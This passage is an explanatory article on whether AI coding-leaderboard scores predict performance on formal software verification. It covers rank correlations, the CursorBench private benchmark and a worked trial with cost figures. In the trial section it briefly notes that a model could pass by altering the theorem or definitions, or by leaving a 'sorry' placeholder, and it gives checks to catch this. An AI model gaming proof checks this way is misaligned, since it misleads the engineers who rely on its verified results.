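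They also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten. These problems should be harder than average, so the first-attempt rate suggests that the model has improved as well as the harness. However, Opus 5.5 may have seen the reference proofs in training, because they had been public since May, whereas no Lean proofs existed for it to have seen.

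The gap is still there on harder code. Ganguly and colleagues had AI agents write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated them into Lean, and kept the 2,045 programs that passed all their tests and gave the same outputs in both languages. The translated programs keep Rust's fixed-size integers and possible crashes, so the proofs have to deal with overflow. EasyProver, which settled all of Verina, proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with 30 minutes for each. Its success rate fell from 66.7% on LeetCode's easy problems to 37.6% on its hard ones. AI agents wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

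### Does the order of models carry over?

VeriContest also has the best data for the second question, because ten models attempted the code and the proofs on the same problems. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula for ρ uses the square of d, the difference between a model's ranks on the two tasks.

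| Model | Code | Proofs | Code rank | Proof rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 13.8% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 12.5% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 13.5% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 5.5% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 6.4% | 6 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 4.6% | 7 | 10 | 9 |
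| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 6.4% | 8 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 6.2% | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.3% | 5.3% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The two models that tie on proofs share ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. The squared differences add up to 37.5, and with n = 10 models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × 37.5 / (10 × (10² − 1)) = 1 − 225/990 ≈ 0.77

Ten models are too few to estimate this apparently strong correlation very precisely. The usual method converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is about 1.03 here. The standard error of z is roughly √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)), or 0.43. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval for ρ from about 0.18 to 0.95. This interval may be too narrow, because the method treats the models as independent and several come from the same company.

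Nearly all of the agreement comes from the gap between the top four models and the other six. The four best coders are also the four best provers, at 12.5% to 13.8%, while the other six prove 4.6% to 6.4%. Within the top four, ρ is 0.2, and within the bottom six it is 0.16. The proof scores in each group are too close to establish much of an order, so these low correlations don't show that coding scores would fail to predict a real difference between close rivals. Two models near 13% on 1,006 problems need to be about 3 points apart to be told apart if their scores are treated as independent, or about 2 points by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The top four span only 1.3 points.

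DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of a model whose coding score does not predict its proof performance. It scores less than 2 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding but proves only 5.5% of the problems, compared with Sonnet's 13.5%. It also scores 39 points above Gemini 3 Flash on coding, yet the two models' proof results are not detectably different.

Skill at writing specifications correlates somewhat less closely with coding skill, with a ρ of 0.67. Gemini 3 Flash ranks ninth in code but third in specifications. Qwen 3.6 writes working code for 82.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 0.4%.

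These conditions favour agreement between the two scores, because both come from the same problems, programming language and kind of single-reply harness. A general coding leaderboard differs from a verification benchmark in all three.

### Models that appear on two separate boards

A fairer test would compare a general coding leaderboard with a separate benchmark of software verification. Among the benchmarks covered so far, no such pair shares more than a few models with matching versions and known settings, so a correlation would mean very little, but the individual comparisons are still informative.

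Three models from 2025 attempted both SWE-bench Pro, under its original tight limits, and the vericoding benchmark:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |

The coding order matches the Verus order exactly. In Dafny the first two models swap places, and in Lean the last two do, though both gaps are small. With only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. With looser limits on SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and GPT-5 41.8%, so an engineer could not have predicted GPT-5's 11-point lead in Verus from those scores.

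Either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 scores 4 to 7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, depending on who runs the test. On CLEVER they are nearly tied, completing 56 and 55 of the 161 tasks. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 passed the tests on six more Verina tasks than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 proved six more programs correct. A difference of six tasks out of 189 is well within the margin of error.

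How models rank on verification can also depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved twice as many programs as GPT-5.4 mini in VeriContest's single-reply test, but GPT-5.4 mini did better in Yao's agent loop, on different tasks and in Lean. Because the two models swapped places, no coding score could predict both results.

The newest models may perform equally well on verification, leaving no ranking for coding scores to predict. Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models ten VeriContest theorems each, at five levels of reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 had scored 99.1%, 96.9% and 87.2% on the corrected SWE-bench Pro. At medium effort, all three proved all ten theorems, so the rank correlation between their coding and verification scores is undefined. Ten theorems are too few to rule out large differences, since a model with a true success rate of 70%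 would prove all ten about 3% of the time. But these results give no reason to prefer the model with the higher coding score.

These models differed much more clearly in cost. At medium effort, Haiku 5.5 cost $0.48 per proved theorem, GPT-6 Astra $2.21 and Fable 5.1 $4.71. Reasoning effort mattered most for a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, which proved none of the ten theorems at medium effort and eight at the two highest settings. A coding score measured at one effort setting may therefore be a poor guide to how well a verification tool works at another.

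### ProofBench and mathematical proofs

Many more current models have scores for mathematical proofs. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) contains 100 private problems in advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, each with a theorem that experts have stated in Lean. A model has up to 40 turns to search Lean's library and test partial proofs, then submits one proof. A high score is good evidence that a model can write Lean proofs. But like FLTEval, the benchmark tests mathematics, so it leaves out much of what makes software hard to verify, including loops, machine integers and program specifications.

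As of 29 October 2026, four entrants had scored 100%: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system. Another four had scored 99%. Lower scores partly reflect whether a model finishes. DeepSeek V4 proves nearly everything it submits, but it scores 16% because it usually runs out of turns before submitting.

Five of the models on ProofBench also have scores on three coding benchmarks in Cognition's announcement of SWE-2. Their ProofBench scores are 100% for Fable 5.1, 99% for GPT-6 Astra, 87% for Kimi K3, 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Grok 4.6. The rank correlation with ProofBench depends heavily on the coding benchmark:

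| Coding benchmark | ρ with ProofBench, same five models |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | −0.1 |

None of these figures is reliable on its own. Two random orderings of five models reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time, and Fable leads Astra on ProofBench by a single problem. The reasoning settings also differ. Epoch AI explains that ProofBench runs each model at one setting, which Vals AI chooses, while FrontierCode reports each model's best. The table does show that someone could find a strong relationship or none, depending on which coding leaderboard they used.

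Models with similar coding scores can perform very differently on ProofBench. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 scored 48.0% and 47.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, but Grok 4.6 scored 51% on ProofBench and Grok 4.7 scored 26%.

### General ability and its limits

There is good reason to expect coding scores to predict verification performance at least roughly. Both kinds of work require careful reasoning, keeping track of details and learning from error messages, and larger or newer models tend to be better at all three. Desai and colleagues' finding that model rankings often agree as strongly across benchmark categories as within them fits this view. The split in VeriContest between four strong models and six weaker ones fits it too.

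But a general factor of this kind mostly separates models that are far apart. A correlation over a wide range of models can be high because the best are much better than the worst at everything. The leading models have similar general ability, so specific training and habits matter more when an engineer is choosing among them. The coding score is therefore more useful for discarding weak candidates than for choosing between strong ones.

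Model rankings differ even between ordinary programming tasks. *DevBench* (2026), which tests nine models in six programming languages, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between continuing a pattern in existing code and understanding the code's purpose, but only 0.16 between understanding its purpose and using a library correctly. Verification also depends on library knowledge, particularly in Lean, so a leaderboard that tests little of it could easily miss a difference that matters for verification. But *DevBench* has no verification tasks, so it can't show how large that difference would be.

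In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), models received only an English description of each problem. Most of them, including the large GPT-OSS 120B, never produced a program that Dafny accepted, but the much smaller Gemma 4-31B sometimes did. The paper suggests this is because Gemma had seen more formal or algorithmic material in training, but doesn't test this explanation. Models also differ in how well they use feedback. In AlgoVeri, Zhao and colleagues found that repair rounds tripled Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny, while GPT-OSS stopped improving early.

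A model's score on one verification project may also be an uncertain guide to its score on another, even in the same proof language. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants*, tested models on two projects in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. One proves facts about basic functions from the language Haskell, and the other verifies distributed systems. The models behaved differently on the two, and in particular, seeing the earlier part of the same file helped more on the distributed systems.

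## Testing models on one's own tasks

A team can turn its own past work into a private benchmark. The tasks then resemble what the team will ask of a model, and an agent can't look up the answers online. Databricks (2026), a data-software company, tests coding agents on its own codebase of several million lines to compare their cost and performance. Cursor, which ran the closed-harness experiment on SWE-bench Pro, has published more about how its benchmark works.

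### CursorBench

Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' daily work with its coding agent. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it. This gives Cursor a real request and the code that an engineer decided to keep.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the prompts are short, with a median of 390 characters, but the median reference solution changes 181 lines. The medians for SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual are 7 to 10 lines.

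In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent gets the code and the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The bug comes from esbuild, a tool that converts the code for older JavaScript systems, and not from the source code itself. The converted code keeps the error from a failed attempt and raises it again after a later attempt succeeds. Anthropic describes two other tasks in a customer story about Cursor. In one, the prompt is just an error trace and the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the model will challenge the user.

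Models can rank differently on these tasks than on public ones. In Cursor's harness, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 8.1 points on CursorBench but trailed it by 5.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

The benchmark also changes quickly. This table compares entries from Cursor's version 4.0 leaderboard in early November 2026 with the same entries on version 4.1 at the start of December:

| Model and effort | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Cost per task (4.1) |
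|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 57.8% | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 52.9% | 56.5% | $9.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (extra high) | 53.1% | 49.9% | $3.13 |
| Grok 4.7 (extra high) | 46.3% | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 48.4% | 48.4% | $1.14 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Sonnet 5.5 were level on version 4.0 but 6.6 points apart on version 4.1. Between the two versions, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Either change could have caused the gap, or it could be due to chance. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but the leaderboard doesn't include the number of tasks or the results for each one, so readers can't work out how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. The costs are easier to use, since Haiku 5.5 matched Grok 4.7 for about a ninth of the price.

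Outsiders can't check the grading either. Epoch AI, which copies its CursorBench results from Cursor, describes the main figure as a correctness score, but when the whole request is "fix", someone has to decide what counts as correct. Independent engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Pro by reading its tasks and tests, which nobody outside Cursor can do for CursorBench.

Cursor also has its own model on the leaderboard. It trained Composer 2 in the same harness and tracked the model's results on CursorBench tasks during training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent benchmarks but led on CursorBench when every model used Cursor's default settings. Either a benchmark biased towards Cursor's model or a model well suited to Cursor's users would produce this pattern. On the harder CursorBench 4.0, Composer 2.5 scored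 27.7% and placed 73rd of 81 entries, so Cursor does publish results unfavourable to its own model.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would cover private benchmarks as well as public ones. The article, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, has been accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*. It describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, without knowing that some of the tasks were unfair or that the model may have seen some of the answers in training.

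Under Ganhotra's proposal, whoever publishes a score would publish with it:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task description omits, such as a function name
- the measures taken against leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

OpenAI published the findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks. Companies usually disclose even less about their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or how it had vetted them.

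Publishing private tasks would ruin them, but a company can document most of its evaluation without doing so. Cursor could publish the number of tasks, how often two reviewers agreed on a grade, and how many tasks it discarded, without revealing any prompts. Readers would still have to take the company's word for these figures unless an outside auditor saw the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

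A team may need to test models on its own tasks, because a benchmark with an audit trail can still be irrelevant to the team's work. For example, even a flawless set of web-programming tasks would be a poor guide to which model can prove theorems about the team's storage system.

### A trial for a verification team

Suppose a team that verifies its software in Lean is choosing between two models, A and B. The team and its results are invented, but the precautions it takes come from problems in the benchmarks above.

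The team draws 60 theorems at random from those it has proved recently and never published. Choosing theorems that its current model failed to prove would put that model at a disadvantage, as Aider's selection of exercises did. For each theorem, the team restores the project to its state just before the proof and deletes the later history so that an agent can't copy the answer. Earlier lemmas stay, since anyone working on the project would have them. If the team also writes programs in its real work, some of the tasks should involve writing programs.

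Before either model runs, an engineer checks the specifications, which can have faults much like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. A specification may dictate an implementation, omit something the project relies on, be too weak to exclude wrong programs, or contradict the comments beside it. To check quickly for weakness, the engineer can test whether a trivial program, such as one that always returns an empty list, satisfies the specification. The specifications then stay fixed. The harness should compare the theorem and the definitions it uses before and after each run, because a model could make a proof easier by changing either.

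Both models run in the agent software the team will use, with the same access to Lean and the same library search. A result from different agent software might not carry over, as CAIS's tests of GPT-5.4 showed.

The models also need equal budgets, which can be set in money, time or number of calls. Equal spending gives a cheaper model more attempts, which is fair if money limits the team. Equal time makes more sense if engineers will be waiting for the answer. The limit has to be realistic, because a low one can make a model look less capable than it is, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Yao's experiment.

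When Lean accepts a proof, the team checks what the proof assumes. Lean has a command for this:

```lean
#print axioms delete_keeps_order
-- 'delete_keeps_order' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx]
```

`propext` is one of Lean's three standard axioms. `sorryAx` means that the proof, or a lemma it uses, contains the placeholder `sorry`, so the theorem isn't proved. Any axiom the model added would appear in the same list. Searching the submitted file for `sorry` is less reliable, because the placeholder may be in another file.

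Finally, an engineer reviews each remaining answer without knowing which model wrote it, as in METR's study of maintainers. The engineer looks for correct programs that are too slow and proofs that will probably break at the next small change. The engineer also records how long the review took. An answer is accepted if it passes every check and the engineer would keep it.

### A 9–3 split

Suppose models A and B both produce an accepted answer on 30 of 60 tasks, and neither does on 18. A alone succeeds on 9 tasks and B alone on 3. A therefore has 39 accepted answers (65%) and B has 33 (55%).

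The *sign test* uses only the 12 tasks on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 9–3, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(12, 9) + C(12, 10) + C(12, 11) + C(12, 12)] / 2¹²
= 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 ≈ 0.15

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the trial doesn't settle the choice. If just one of B's three wins had gone to A, the split would have been 10–2, with p ≈ 0.04, and the conclusion would have changed.

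The trial doesn't show that the models are equal either. A's 10-point lead has a paired standard error of 5.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 21 points. A could therefore be much better than B or very slightly worse.

#### More tasks

If 120 tasks produced the same proportions, the split would be 18–6 and p would be about 0.02, but the team can't count on that. The table shows how likely the trial is to detect that A is better, assuming that the models differ on a fifth of all tasks and A wins three quarters of those.

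| Tasks | Tasks on which the models differ | Smallest lead with p below 0.05 | Chance that A achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 10–2 | 39% |
| 120 | 24 | 18–6 | 61% |
| 240 | 48 | 32–16 | about 93% |

With 60 tasks, the trial would probably miss a real 10-point difference. The team should decide on the number of tasks in advance. If it keeps adding tasks until p falls below 0.05, it will find a "significant" difference between equal models far more than 5% of the time.

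#### More runs

The team could instead run each model several times on the same 60 tasks, since some of the 12 disagreements may be due to chance. Two models that each solve a task half the time will, on average, disagree on it in half of all trials.

Suppose two thirds of the variance in A's lead comes from this kind of luck, and the rest from which theorems the team happened to draw. Averaging five runs divides the luck by five and leaves the rest alone, so the standard error becomes

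5.6 × √(1/3 + (2/3)/5) ≈ 3.8 points

If A's average lead were still 10 points, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 17.5 points, which excludes zero. Doubling the number of tasks to 120 would lower the standard error by almost as much, to 4.0 points. Five runs of 60 tasks use far more computing than one run of 120, but they don't require preparing 60 more theorems. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error on these 60 tasks would stay above 3.2 points.

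If the team counts the five runs of a theorem as five separate tasks, it will probably underestimate the standard error. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies. It has only ten tasks, in areas such as billing and tax, and each of eight set-ups ran each task eight times, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led with 38.8%, or 31 of its 80 runs. The standard error would be 5.4 points if those 80 runs were independent, but 15.4 points if the model either always solved or always failed each task, because the runs would then contain no more information than ten attempts. The true figure is somewhere in between.

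Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. Snorkel AI now reports how often a model solves a Senior SWE-Bench task on one trial, on at least one of three, and on all three. For proofs, success on at least one of three trials is often enough, though the team still pays for all three.

### Cost per accepted proof

The better prover may not be the better purchase. In this example, all the costs are invented, an engineer's hour costs $100, and a theorem that the model fails takes an engineer three hours to prove by hand:

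| Invented figures for 60 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $360 | $60 |
| Answers to review | 45 | 36 |
| Review time per answer | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cost of review | $1,500 | $600 |
| Accepted answers | 39 | 33 |
| Cost per accepted answer | $48 | $20 |
| Proving the rest by hand | $6,300 | $8,100 |
| Total | $8,160 | $8,760 |

B costs less than half as much per accepted answer, but A is cheaper overall because it leaves engineers fewer theorems to prove by hand. A costs $1,200 more to run and review and yields six more proofs, or $200 per extra proof. If the six-proof lead is real, A is worth the money when proving a theorem by hand takes more than two hours. If A's true lead is only three proofs, the break-even point rises to four hours.

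In both cases, engineer time costs more than the model. A team that compared only model charges would miss most of the difference between A and B.

The team could also use both models, sending every theorem to B and then giving A the 27 on which B fails. A succeeds on 9 of those, which leaves 18 to prove by hand and lowers the total cost to about $6,700, less than with either model alone. This works because Lean and the reviewer identify B's failures, and the team doesn't need to know which model is better.

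### When a leaderboard is enough

If each theorem takes an hour to prepare, a trial with 60 of them costs $6,000 in engineer time. Choosing A over B would save the team in the example only a tenth of that on 60 theorems, so the trial would pay for itself only if the team expected to prove several hundred more. Ordinary coding tasks can take much longer to prepare (40 hours each for FrontierCode) because someone also has to write and check the tests.

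The result also goes out of date quickly. The top seven entries on CursorBench at the start of December all used models that weren't in the early November table. A team that keeps its tasks and harness can test a new model just by doing the runs and reviewing the results. It will sometimes need new theorems, though, because it may publish some of the old proofs and because the project changes. If it tries many models on the same 60 tasks, luck will probably make one of them look better than it is.

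For everyday programming, where mistakes do little harm and switching models is easy, a public leaderboard is usually good enough. It also helps in making a shortlist, especially if it runs every model in the same harness and lists the costs, as Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified did in September 2026. The top eight models scored between 93.4% and 97.0%, which is barely enough of a difference to separate the first from the eighth. Their costs ranged from $0.10 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $2.05 for Claude Fable 5, so price is a better basis than rank for choosing among them.

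For verification, a team should also use a proof benchmark to make its shortlist, because coding scores are better at ruling out weak provers than at ranking strong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is second in Vals AI's table, 0.6 points behind the leader, but a model of the same name was among the weaker provers on VeriContest. The version in Vals AI's table may be newer and better at proofs. It costs ten cents a task, so a team could cheaply test it on a few of its own theorems.
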